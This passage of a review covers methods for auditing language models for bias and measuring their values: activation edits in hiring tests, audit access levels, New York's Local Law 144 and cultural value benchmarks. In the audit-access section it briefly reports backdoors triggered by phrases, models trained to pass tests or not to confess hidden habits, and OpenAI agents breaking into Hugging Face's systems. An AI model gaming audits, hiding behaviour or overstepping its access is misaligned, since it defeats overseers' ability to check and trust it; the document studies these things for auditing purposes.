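Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open models. They built one direction for race and another for gender in much the way Cho and colleagues built their moral direction, using short synthetic texts about people from different groups. As the model read a résumé, they changed its activations at every layer and every token:

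$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \sum_{d}\left(\langle \mathbf{v},\mathbf{u}_d\rangle - b_d\right)\mathbf{u}_d$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of activations at one layer, $\mathbf{u}_d$ is the direction for race or gender, and $\langle \mathbf{v},\mathbf{u}_d\rangle$ is how far the activations lie along that direction. $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every applicant's activations to that midpoint along the direction and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

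The gaps fell to under 1 point in most cases and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés that listed membership of an alumni network instead of a name. Before the edit, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, but an edit aimed at race and gender probably would not remove a preference for prestige.

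The edit had side effects. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5 to 67 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of this 13.5-point rise. Even closing a 15-point gap entirely by interviewing more of the disfavoured group would raise the overall rate by only 7.5 points, so the edit seems to have made this model more lenient as well as fairer.

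The experiment goes further than an audit because it shows that the decisions depend on activations related to race and gender. That isn't yet evidence of an encoded value in the causal sense, because a race direction tracks the applicant's race rather than a value, and the model's reason for treating applicants differently may be encoded elsewhere in the model.

An earlier paper, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), tested two much smaller models on invented college and job applications, using 100 names for each of four racial groups. Gemma 2B admitted 62 percent of applicants with White names and 49.75 percent of those with Black names, a bias in the opposite direction from that of the larger models. LLaMA 3.2 3B favoured Asian over White job applicants by more than 25 points. Because bias varies this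 much between models, a finding about one can't be assumed to hold for another.

Instructions not to discriminate made some of these biases worse. Other such instructions led Gemma to reject everyone, which treated applicants equally but made the decisions useless. Nguyen and Tan then searched for a "race subspace", a set of 500 directions in Gemma's activations that together represent the applicant's race. To find it, they copied the activations along a set of directions from one applicant to another, and adjusted the directions until the decision changed as it would if the name had changed. At the best layer, copying the activations had the same effect as changing the name up to 85 percent of the time. Replacing each applicant's activations in this subspace with the average over all races cut their measure of bias by 57 percent for admissions and 38 percent for hiring.

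Editing the subspace found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring by 63 percent. But when the researchers presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, the edit made Gemma reject nearly everyone. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the edit did no better than averaging all the activations at that layer. The edit transferred even less well in LLaMA. Karvonen and Marks knew of this failure and deliberately built their directions from texts unlike the résumés they tested, and their edit did transfer. Their better result could be due to using larger models or to editing every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token.

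### How much an auditor needs to see

An outsider can find a hiring gap in a model's answers, but editing activations requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, in which auditors see only outputs, from white-box access to everything inside the model. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

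Casper and colleagues argue that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test, so an audit's findings depend on what the auditor thinks to ask. Output tests are therefore bad at finding rare failures, such as a backdoor that activates only on a certain phrase. A system may also pass a simple test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the problem. With white-box access to the model's internals, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, inspect their causes, and briefly retrain the model to check for hidden dangerous abilities.

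Cen and Alur argue that an auditor can't tell how a finished system behaves from its training data, training procedure or untrained design, because the same ingredients can produce models that behave differently. Access to outputs lets an auditor test the system itself, much as a crash test does for a car. It also reveals few trade secrets, and the same test works on models with different designs. Cen and Alur therefore treat output access as the minimum for any audit. They agree that it isn't always enough, because outputs can't show what the developers intended, which often matters in law.

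The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over how far to trust the outputs. Cen and Alur say that the results of output audits are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice. That holds only for inputs like those the auditor tried, and only if the model and its developer treat the audit like ordinary use. The hiring study illustrates the limit on inputs, because its simple prompts gave a false impression of fairness. But Karvonen and Marks discovered this from outputs alone, by writing better prompts.

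Recent experiments suggest that how much an auditor gains from access to a model depends on the purpose of the audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and varied how many queries they could make, how large they were and how much of the audited model they could see. More queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average scores, but access was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for another. These two tasks used small classifiers trained on artificial data, so the results could differ for a large language model. A third task, detecting lies, used large language models, and most of the benefit of access came from seeing a single layer of activations.

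Access also helps only if auditors can use it. In the AuditBench experiments, the investigator did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts and returned the outputs, and it succeeded in up to 58 percent of runs. Tools that read or changed activations did worse, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 percent, below that of ordinary chat. The best tools helped mainly with models that had learned their habits from documents describing them, and much less with models trained on example conversations, particularly those that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained most heavily not to confess. The results also come from one fairly small AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a better one might make better use of the model's internals.

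Developers usually decide what outsiders see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internals as highly limited, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that competition is making companies more secretive. Developers may keep this control even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

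### A law that requires bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers who use automated tools to assess candidates for jobs or promotions in the city must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the country. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

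The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The New York law sets no such threshold. It also doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, according to the official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC DCWP, 2023), although other laws against discrimination still apply.

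These audits normally use records of real applicants, not matched pairs, so a low ratio may reflect differences in qualifications. Clear unequal treatment can also produce a ratio above 0.8. In the invented example of 1,000 pairs, the ratio is 36/40, or 0.9, although the paired test shows that chance is a very unlikely explanation. Even Gemma's admission rates, 49.75 percent against 62, would just pass. Real records do have the advantage of coming from the tool as the employer uses it, with the kind of company details that caused serious problems in the hiring study. An auditor with access to the employer's own prompt could run matched pairs through it, keeping those details while controlling for qualifications.

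The result also depends on the size of the audit. With 100 pairs instead of 1,000 and the same rates, 6 pairs would favour A and 2 would favour B. McNemar's statistic would be 2, and a difference that size could easily arise by chance. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a presumption in law. A tool will usually pass a small audit if the auditor presumes it is fair until the data show otherwise, but the same audit would not be enough if the employer had to show that the tool is fair. The city has set no specific standard for statistical significance.

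Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for published audits and found 116, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500 companies. Since employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. Many of the published audits were missing race or sex data for some applicants, and the law forbids auditors from inferring it. Depending on how those applicants fared, the true ratios could often be below four-fifths.

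Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency responsible has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decisions a priority. The note advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

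## How value benchmarks differ from response audits

Like response audits, most value benchmarks use only a model's outputs, not its internal workings. Examples include the rankings that Chiu and colleagues built from thousands of dilemmas and the cultural surveys that Khan and colleagues criticised. An auditor and a benchmark designer might send a model the same question, but they would compare the answer with different things.

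| | Response audit | Value benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Events: particular answers that are harmful or unequal | A trait: a priority that should hold across situations |
| Standard | No harm, or equal treatment of matched inputs | Usually closeness to a reference profile |
| Theory needed | What counts as harm, or which differences ought not to matter | Which values exist, and which answers express them |
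| How items combine | The auditor counts failures or compares pairs, and one serious failure can matter by itself | The researcher averages many items into a score for each value |
| What a bad score means | The model did something wrong | The model differs from the reference, which may or may not be a fault |
| Conclusion allowed | The model fails at about this rate on inputs like these | The model favours this value on items like these, if the test is reliable and valid |

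Helping with 5 percent of dangerous requests is a fault no matter who reads the result, but giving answers far from Japan's survey results is a fault only if the model ought to resemble the Japanese public, which requires a separate argument.

Good benchmark scores also need careful interpretation. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, ten models answered a survey as an average person from each of 20 countries, and their answers matched the real ones most closely for India. But India is near the average of the 20 countries, and the models gave answers near that average for every country. The researchers therefore divided each country's distance from that average by the models' distance from that country. On this ratio, where higher is better, the United States came first with 1.99 and India scored 1.02.

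*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) points out that a model can also match a country's average answers without reproducing the correlations between answers to different questions. For example, if religious people in a country mostly disapprove of divorce, a model could match the country's averages on religion and divorce even though its own answers to the two questions varied independently.

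### Equality in four formats

The simplest benchmark format is an agreement scale. The World Values Survey asks whether "men should have more right to a job than women" when jobs are scarce, with five options from strong agreement to strong disagreement. A researcher can put the question to a model, score the answer from 1 to 5 and compare it with any country's average. This assumes that the model's opinion of a general statement reflects what it would favour in a particular case, and that it isn't just giving the answer that sounds best. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that standard questionnaires contain obvious clues to the value behind each item, which let models give socially desirable answers. When the researchers reworded the items to hide those clues, models answered items about the same value less consistently.

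A forced-choice dilemma makes a model choose between equality and another value. Suppose a bakery must lay off one of two equally good bakers, a single woman or a man whose family lives on his wage. The owner can draw lots or keep the man. If a model chooses the equal option in 70 of 100 such dilemmas, it scores 0.7. The format assumes that the two options differ mainly in the named values and that both are defensible. If the second option were to keep the man because he is a man, it would be illegal in many countries, and the dilemma would partly test knowledge of the law. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) makes a basic distinction between tests with right answers and tests without them, and uses only dilemmas of the second kind. It also cites an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the option in one position up to 92 percent of the time, so researchers should present each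 dilemma with its options in both orders. In the paper's own tests, changing the role, topic or language moved models' scores by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. Such benchmarks are therefore more reliable for comparing how far models lean towards a value than for measuring how far any one model leans.

Song and colleagues use a third format, in which the model doesn't have to choose or write anything. They take 104 real requests for advice or information, each with five prewritten replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and had filled in a values questionnaire. A reply counts as expressing a value if people who hold that value more strongly tended to identify with it, with a correlation of at least 0.3. For the bakery owner, a reply that recommends drawing lots might be linked to universalism,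 the closest of Schwartz's ten values to equality. The model's score for a value $v$ is

$$L_v=\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{q=1}^{n_v}\bar{\ell}_{v,q}$$

Here $n_v$ is the number of requests with at least one reply linked to the value, and $\bar{\ell}_{v,q}$ is the average log-probability of the linked replies to request $q$. A reply's log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model would write it word for word.

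This method assumes that a reply is probable because of the values in it, but length also affects probability. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a reply of 40 tokens has a log-probability of −27.7 and one of 60 tokens has −41.6, whatever they recommend. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with averages per token, and their main result held. The profiles still agreed only weakly with those from questionnaires. The method also assumes that the model might plausibly write such replies. To test this, the researchers had each model write ten replies of its own to every request, then ranked these and the five prewritten replies by probability. The most probable prewritten reply typically came fourth. The study covers only open models because companies rarely release the probabilities this method needs.

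In the last format, the bakery owner asks for advice, the model replies freely, and a person or another model judges which values the reply supports. This format is closest to ordinary use, but it relies on the judge being able to recognise a value in the text. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) applied five automatic scoring methods to the same free answers. One method found a value in 53 percent of them, while the others found one in 96 or 97 percent. Three human annotators agreed only moderately about a sample of 200 answers, with an agreement score of about 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

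Chetvergov and colleagues also tested whether the formats agree about a model's values. They used 5,144 situations and had open models rate prewritten responses one at a time, choose between them in pairs, and write their own. They then ranked Schwartz's ten values for each model in each format. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. In one situation, GLM-4.7 rated a response offering support and financial advice highest, but a different response won all eight of its paired comparisons. When the model wrote its own answer, it concentrated on legal options and safety. Some of the disagreement with free answers may come from the scoring methods. Even so, researchers who claim that a model values equality should state which format they used.

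### Two benchmark designs

*ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to bring questionnaires closer to real use. The researchers collected items from 44 psychological questionnaires, covering 453 values and traits, and had a language model turn each statement into a request for advice. The survey statement about scarce jobs might become "Should I give men priority when jobs are scarce?" The tested model answered freely, and GPT-4 Turbo rated how far the answer leaned towards yes, from 0 to 10. For items that oppose a value, the researchers subtracted the rating from 10, so an answer rated 1 on the jobs question would score 9 for equality. In 80 percent of the cases they checked, people agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about which of two answers should score higher.

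The six models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, all scored high on security, benevolence, self-direction and universalism and low on power. A model's advice could conflict with its rating of the original statement. ValueBench has no reference profile, so researchers can use its scores to compare models but not to tell which population a model resembles. Psychologists had validated the original items with people, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that rewording them may have introduced errors.

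Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Compass Benchmarks*, worried that fixed questions leak into training data and stop distinguishing between models. Their online platform has a language model write new questions whenever a tested model changes or a new one appears. In simplified form, it looks for questions $x$ that maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\,D(x)+\alpha\,I(x)$$

where $D(x)$ is how much the models' values differ in their answers, $I(x)$ is how clearly the answers express values at all, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. A scoring system that combines a large and a small language model then identifies the values in each answer.

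Four leading models got nearly the same scores on a fixed set of questions. Their scores differed more on the new questions, which Yao and colleagues take as evidence that their method is more informative. But the generator selects questions on which models disagree. If models give similar advice on most everyday problems, as the tight clustering in Zhang and colleagues' study might suggest, the platform will exaggerate how much a user's choice of model matters.

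The platform covers 33 models and 27 dimensions from four systems: Schwartz's ten values, five moral foundations such as loyalty and fairness, six dimensions designed for language models, and six categories of safety risk. It also compares each model's Schwartz profile with survey results from different countries. The safety part is a response audit, since less toxicity is clearly better. Higher scores on Schwartz's values aren't clearly better or worse, yet by default the platform ranks models by their average across all the dimensions of a system. An average of power and universalism is hard to interpret because, in Schwartz's theory, pursuing one tends to conflict with pursuing the other. Users can instead choose their own dimensions and weights, which makes more sense.

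### Advice for users in ten countries

One study of personal advice is hard to classify as either an audit or a benchmark. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, such as whether an eldest child should take a job abroad when ageing parents need help. For nine countries, the models received each dilemma in the local language, in the local language with a sentence naming the user's country, and in English with that sentence. An English version without a country named represented users in the United States. With 28 versions of each dilemma, the three models gave 840 answers in total.

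Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted an anchor, which was the country's average answer to a related question in the World Values Survey, converted to the same scale:

$$\text{gap} = s - \left(1 + 4\,\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the advice score, $x$ is the country's average answer, and $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the ends of the question's scale. The mean gap was +0.76, so the advice was on average more individualist than the anchors. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at +1.85, and negative only for Japan, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models give Western-style advice to people outside the West and rely on an outdated stereotype of the Japanese.

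Averaging the published scores by country suggests another explanation.

| Users' country | Advice | Anchor | Gap (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The advice for Nigeria and Japan differs by only 0.23 points, while the anchors differ by 2.06, so about nine-tenths of the contrast between the two countries comes from the survey data. The advice was also well above the American anchor, so the gaps don't show that models give everyone advice suited to Americans.

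The anchors have a serious problem, because most of the survey questions cited for them are about something else. Jeripity Venkata cites question 45 of the World Values Survey's seventh wave for attitudes to divorce, but that question is about greater respect for authority. Question 75, cited for gender roles, is about confidence in universities. Question 71, cited for deference to authority, is about confidence in the government, and question 31, cited for obedience, is about whether men make better business executives. Only the question on religion matches its label. Either the study gives the wrong question numbers, or it compares eight of its ten dilemmas with the wrong data. The second seems more likely, because China has the lowest possible anchor on question 71 and Mexico the highest, which would fit high trust in government in China and low trust in Mexico. If so, the study used Indians'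 confidence in their universities to score advice that an Indian woman should keep her job after marriage, and counted that advice as far from Indian values as a result.

Some anchors are also exactly 1.00 or 5.00. Under the study's formula, Japan could score 5.00 for religion only if every Japanese respondent said religion was not at all important. The calculation may have used the lowest and highest country averages instead of the ends of the scale. If so, an anchor of 3 would be halfway between those two averages, while an advice score of 3 means balanced advice, so subtracting one from the other would make little sense.

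As a benchmark, then, the study gives little reliable evidence about how far the advice is from local values. But it also contains something close to a matched-pair audit, which needs no anchors. Answers to the English dilemmas averaged 4.23 when the prompt named no country. When the user added a sentence saying where they were from, the average was 3.05 for India and 4.40 for Germany. The judges knew the user's country, which could have influenced their scores. However, English was also used as Nigeria's local language, so one set of "Nigerian" prompts was identical to the American set and never mentioned Nigeria. The judges gave those answers 4.17, close to the American 4.23, so knowing the country seems to have had little effect there.

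The models appear to change their advice according to a user's stated nationality, although ten dilemmas are a small sample. An auditor who required equal treatment would consider the change for Indian users a fault, but a benchmark designer who wanted advice to reflect local values would consider it a strength if Indians really are more collectivist than Americans. The study is both an audit and a benchmark, and its data can't show which standard is right.

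### Passing one test and failing the other

A model can match a reference profile and still discriminate. Suppose people choose the equal option in 70 percent of a set of dilemmas, and a model does too, so it gets a perfect score. If the 30 percent where the model chooses otherwise are all the dilemmas that involve one ethnic minority, it treats that minority unequally every time, and a matched-pair audit would quickly find this. The two standards can also conflict. In a country where most people think men should get priority when jobs are scarce, a hiring model could move closer to the national profile by favouring men, and would then fail an audit for sex discrimination.

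A model can also score well on fairness tests but fail to recognise when groups should be treated differently. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups identically. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two of these tests, BBQ and a set of decisions on matters such as loans and jobs. The researchers then wrote eight tests that mix questions where groups should be treated alike with questions where a difference matters. In one question, a synagogue is hiring an executive director. American law lets it limit the search to Reform Jews, so a model that says religion can't be a factor is wrong. Neither model often scored above 0.75 on these tests, and telling larger models to avoid bias usually made them worse at recognising legitimate differences.

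Four of the eight tests are about facts or law. The other four resemble value benchmarks because each uses an explicit value judgement as its standard, such as that an assumption that fits a stereotype does more harm than one that doesn't. Someone who rejects that judgement could reasonably accept some of the models' answers that were marked wrong.

The low scores also may not reflect a preference for identical treatment. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can recognise the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut, because the questions require them to spot a difference and work out its implications at once. When the researchers split the task into those two steps, ten models did significantly better across four benchmarks. A model that changes its answer when given help with the reasoning may never have had a strong preference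 for identical treatment.

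## How a benchmark for one culture's values is built

Before comparing a model with a country's values, the builder of a benchmark has to decide what those values are. The builder also has to choose which situations to ask about, who writes the questions, which language to write them in first, and how to score the answers.

These choices can differ widely between benchmarks. C-Voice, which Hu and colleagues built for their study of value neurons, covers twelve Chinese values. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on dilemmas drawn from Indonesian news. *KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares models' answers with those from a large survey of South Koreans. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 values for Sri Lanka, chosen using a smaller survey.

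| Benchmark | Source of the values | Test items | Writer | What scores well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Voice | List of 12 values | 2,400 stories with two choices | GPT-4o-mini | Supporting the choice that upholds the value |
| Pancasila-Dilemmas | Five state principles | 1,834 dilemmas with four choices | GPT-4o, checked by two proofreaders | Choosing what respondents chose |
| KorNAT | No list, only opinions on current issues | About 4,000 statements with a five-point scale | GPT-3.5, revised by people | Choosing what respondents chose |
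| LKValues | Survey of 205 people | 1,000 pairs of statements | People adapting exam questions (491 items) and Gemini (509) | Matching an answer key |

### Whose values

Indonesia's founding state ideology, Pancasila (from the Sanskrit for "five principles"), provides an official list of the country's values. The principles are belief in one God, just and civilised humanity, national unity, democracy guided by wisdom, and social justice. Supryadi and colleagues use them as the five categories of their benchmark.

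The values in C-Voice are prosperity, democracy, justice, rule of law, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. Hu and colleagues describe them as "the fundamental value systems embedded in Chinese society", but give no survey evidence that Chinese people hold them. The names match the "core socialist values" that the Chinese state promotes, and several definitions are political. Prosperity includes military strength. Freedom includes the nation's right to choose its own path of development, so a high score for freedom on C-Voice may not mean what most English-speaking readers would assume.

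An official list of values is short and public, and it suits a company that has to meet a government's expectations. But it records what a state wants its citizens to value, which may differ from the values they live by. Supryadi and colleagues argue that Pancasila also guides how Indonesians behave in daily life. Hu and colleagues treat the Chinese list as a case study and point out that their procedure would work with other lists. This addresses the complaint that the list is narrow, but doesn't show how many Chinese people share its values.

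The Indonesian results allow a rough test of whether people choose by the official principles, Pancasila. Models answered every dilemma twice, once without special instructions and once after a prompt to answer as a citizen who practises Pancasila. If the respondents had chosen by Pancasila, the prompt should have brought the models' answers closer to theirs. Most models moved slightly further away. GPT-5.4, for example, matched respondents 51.5 percent of the time without the prompt and 50.3 percent with it. Supryadi and colleagues suspect that models understand Pancasila poorly, but the respondents may also have had other reasons for their choices. The test doesn't settle the question, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's match rate rose from 42.5 to 50.4 percent with the prompt.

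Sri Lanka has no official list of national values, so Muthugala and colleagues ran a survey. They took questions from the World Values Survey, a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, and an online political test called the Political Compass. They also asked seven chatbots for values typical of Sri Lanka, which added 15 candidate values for a total of 51. The survey was online for 30 days in Sinhala, Tamil and English and drew 205 respondents, short of its target of 385. The researchers kept the 40 values that more than half of the respondents endorsed.

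With so few respondents, some values could have landed on either side of the cut-off by chance. The margin of error for a share $p$ among $n$ respondents is

$$\text{margin} = z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $z$ depends on how confident one wants to be. (Muthugala and colleagues add a correction for the size of the population, which makes almost no difference here.) They chose a confidence level of 85 percent, for which $z$ is 1.44. With 205 respondents and 50 percent endorsement, the margin is 5.0 percentage points. At the more usual 95 percent level, $z$ is 1.96 and the margin is 6.8 points.

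Equality (52.5 percent) and justice (52.7 percent) made the list, while community (46.9 percent) and wealth (46.0 percent) did not. All four are within the margin of error of the cut-off even at the 85 percent confidence level, so they could easily have come out differently in a second survey. At the 95 percent level, belonging, spirituality and social standing are uncertain too. These margins also assume a random sample, so they don't cover the bias from surveying online volunteers.

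The wording of the questions may matter more than the sample. Only 7.9 percent of respondents endorsed anti-corruption and 10.7 percent democracy, and it is hard to believe that so few Sri Lankans object to corruption. Muthugala and colleagues warn against reading these figures as the social importance of each value, but they still used them to decide which values to drop. In their pilot, many people rated "political freedom" as unimportant when asked about it by name but supported it more strongly when a scenario described it.

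The researchers also seem to have applied the cut-off unevenly. Eight values that fell below it, including wealth and political freedom, appear in the keyword list for a training set they built alongside the benchmark. One of their sample benchmark items is labeled "Peace", a value that only 31.6 percent of respondents endorsed.

A majority rule can also remove a value that matters greatly to a minority. Suppose everyone in a group that makes up 20 percent of the population holds a value, and so do 30 percent of everyone else. Overall support is only 44 percent, so the value is dropped. Muthugala and colleagues defend the 50 percent threshold as a compromise, because a two-thirds threshold would have removed more of the values on which communities differ. They also acknowledge that some groups in their sample were very small. The sample included 162 Sinhalese respondents and three Burghers,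 a small community of partly European descent.

Lee and colleagues asked South Koreans about current issues instead of using a list of values. They surveyed 6,174 people, and each of the roughly 4,000 questions received an average of 219 answers. They put the average error at 5.5 percent. For an evenly split question, the formula above gives a margin of error of 6.6 points at the 95 percent level, about the same as in Sri Lanka.

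The Korean survey's advantage is how the researchers chose and checked respondents. They recruited by age and gender and discarded the answers of people who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves. They also gave more weight to groups with too few respondents. People aged 60 and over were 19.96 percent of the population but 11.47 percent of respondents, so weighting by age alone would count each of their answers about 1.7 times (19.96/11.47). The researchers then multiplied the age weight by weights for education, region and income. Multiplying the weights treats the traits as unrelated, but education and income tend to go together, so the correction is only approximate.

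Even a well-weighted national average can hide large differences within a country. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected values from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On Schwartz's questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as the cultures differed from one another (0.354). Participants described both their own values and those they thought their community expected, and the two did not fully match. A benchmark's builder has to decide which set the model should resemble. KorNAT's survey records personal opinions, whereas an official list is probably closer to public expectations. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, write that there is no "view from nowhere", and that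 the framework behind a test can affect whose perspectives the test represents.

### Which situations

The situations a benchmark asks about can change which values people appear to prioritize. Yao and colleagues had participants rank the values behind their answers to concrete questions. Conformity carried more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but much less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). A benchmark full of legal disputes would therefore make these participants look more conformist than one about careers and marriage.

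Asking only abstract questions doesn't solve the problem. Participants' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

News reports are a convenient source of realistic situations. Supryadi and colleagues started with 279,362 headlines that Kompas, a major Indonesian news site, published in 2024. Removing similar headlines left 9,155, and GPT-4o classified 2,075 of these as suggesting a dilemma. The resulting questions come from real disputes, but their mix of topics reflects one site's coverage of one year. In the final set, 552 dilemmas concern democracy and only 92 concern religion, the first of the five principles. Indonesia elected a president in 2024, which may partly explain the difference.

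Lee and colleagues drew on a wider range of news. They took 1,519 keywords from lists of frequent words in the political, economic and social coverage of 54 Korean news companies, and added 125 from reports on social conflict. Using news keywords made the questions topical, but such questions date quickly. The keywords cover the year to July 2023, and the researchers say the benchmark needs regular updates.

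C-Voice has 200 test stories for each value, but Hu and colleagues based them on only two conflicts per value. One of the conflicts for dedication, for example, is between personal interests and social responsibilities. A model's score on a value may therefore depend heavily on how it responds to those two conflicts.

For the first part of LKValues, Muthugala and colleagues used Sinhala questions written to match Sri Lankan government examinations. A language model flagged about 1,600 questions that seemed to involve one of their values, and people selected 491 that tested values and not just knowledge. They turned each question into a pair of statements, and the tested model must decide whether one, both or neither is justifiable.

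### Who writes the questions

Language models wrote many of the items in all four benchmarks, and C-Voice relies on language models most. GPT-4o-mini first writes a description of a conflict between a value and a tempting alternative. It then writes a first-person story about someone who faces that conflict, followed by two choices. One choice upholds the value despite the sacrifice, and the other gives it up for short-term or personal gain. For most stories, the model also writes a rationale for why upholding the value is the most ethical choice.

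For each of the twelve values, this produced 6,000 stories with rationales, which Hu and colleagues used to look for value neurons, and 200 without rationales, for testing models. In total, there were 72,000 stories with rationales and 2,400 without.

Hu and colleagues say that the choices involve meaningful trade-offs, but the option that violates the value is supposed to be short-sighted or selfish. A model that only avoids selfish options could therefore score well on patriotism, dedication and integrity alike. Conflicts between two values on the list, such as a protest that serves freedom but disturbs harmony, are harder, and a model's answers to them would reveal much more about its priorities.

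Hu and colleagues don't mention having Chinese readers check the stories. They defend the quality of C-Voice by reporting that neurons found with it affect models' answers more than neurons found with older datasets do. C-Voice may therefore be a better tool for finding neurons, but this result doesn't show that people in China would recognise the stories as conflicts over these values.

The model that writes the dilemmas may also bring its own values into the test, because it influences which conflicts seem natural and which options seem reasonable. Some evidence suggests that models give a narrow picture of a culture. When Yao and colleagues had models simulate members of the four Asian cultures, the simulated people varied less than real ones and resembled adults under 45 more than older adults. Their answers were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to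 what participants themselves valued. Simulating a survey respondent is a different task from writing a dilemma, but the same tendency could easily produce conventional stories.

Lee and colleagues wrote KorNAT's separate test of Korean general knowledge without language models because they feared errors. For social values they had no textbooks to work from, and they argue that drafting with GPT-3.5 reduced the influence of human bias. Using GPT-3.5 may have reduced the researchers' own bias, but it introduced the model's. Their better defence is that 34 people revised the drafts and seven of them then checked the results.

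Supryadi and colleagues had two Indonesian doctoral students review all 2,075 dilemmas that GPT-4o generated. The students rejected 241 and asked for changes to 121. In Sri Lanka, students from the Sinhalese, Tamil, Muslim and Burgher communities checked the benchmark. Such reviews can remove a bad question but are less likely to add a conflict that the model left out.

The values of the model that writes a benchmark's questions matter more when that model also determines the right answers. In KorNAT and Pancasila-Dilemmas, people answered the questions, so the models that wrote them could influence the topics and options but not which answer scored best. GPT-4o also had no obvious advantage on the dilemmas it had written, matching respondents 50.4 percent of the time without the Pancasila prompt, slightly less often than GPT-5.4. In C-Voice, GPT-4o-mini wrote the choice that counts as upholding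 the value, so any error in how it portrays Chinese patriotism directly affects the score.

Models can also make mistakes when they sort items by value. In *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) asked three models to label 300 Nepali YouTube comments about migration by stance and motive. When the models had to label every comment, they agreed with one another more than three native speakers did (0.72 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the speakers judged that 39 percent of the comments expressed no stance on migration. Once the models could decline to label a comment, they matched the speakers' shared judgements at least as well as an individual speaker did. GPT-4o similarly had to assign every Indonesian dilemma to one of the five principles, although the proofreaders checked its labels.

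### Which language comes first

The language a benchmark is first written in matters because the names of values don't always translate well. One of the 40 Sri Lankan values is "shamefulness", which 87.6 percent of respondents endorsed. Muthugala and colleagues use the word for decency, sexual propriety and saving face, though to an English speaker it sounds like a fault. A model that has learned only the usual English meaning might well get an item about it wrong.

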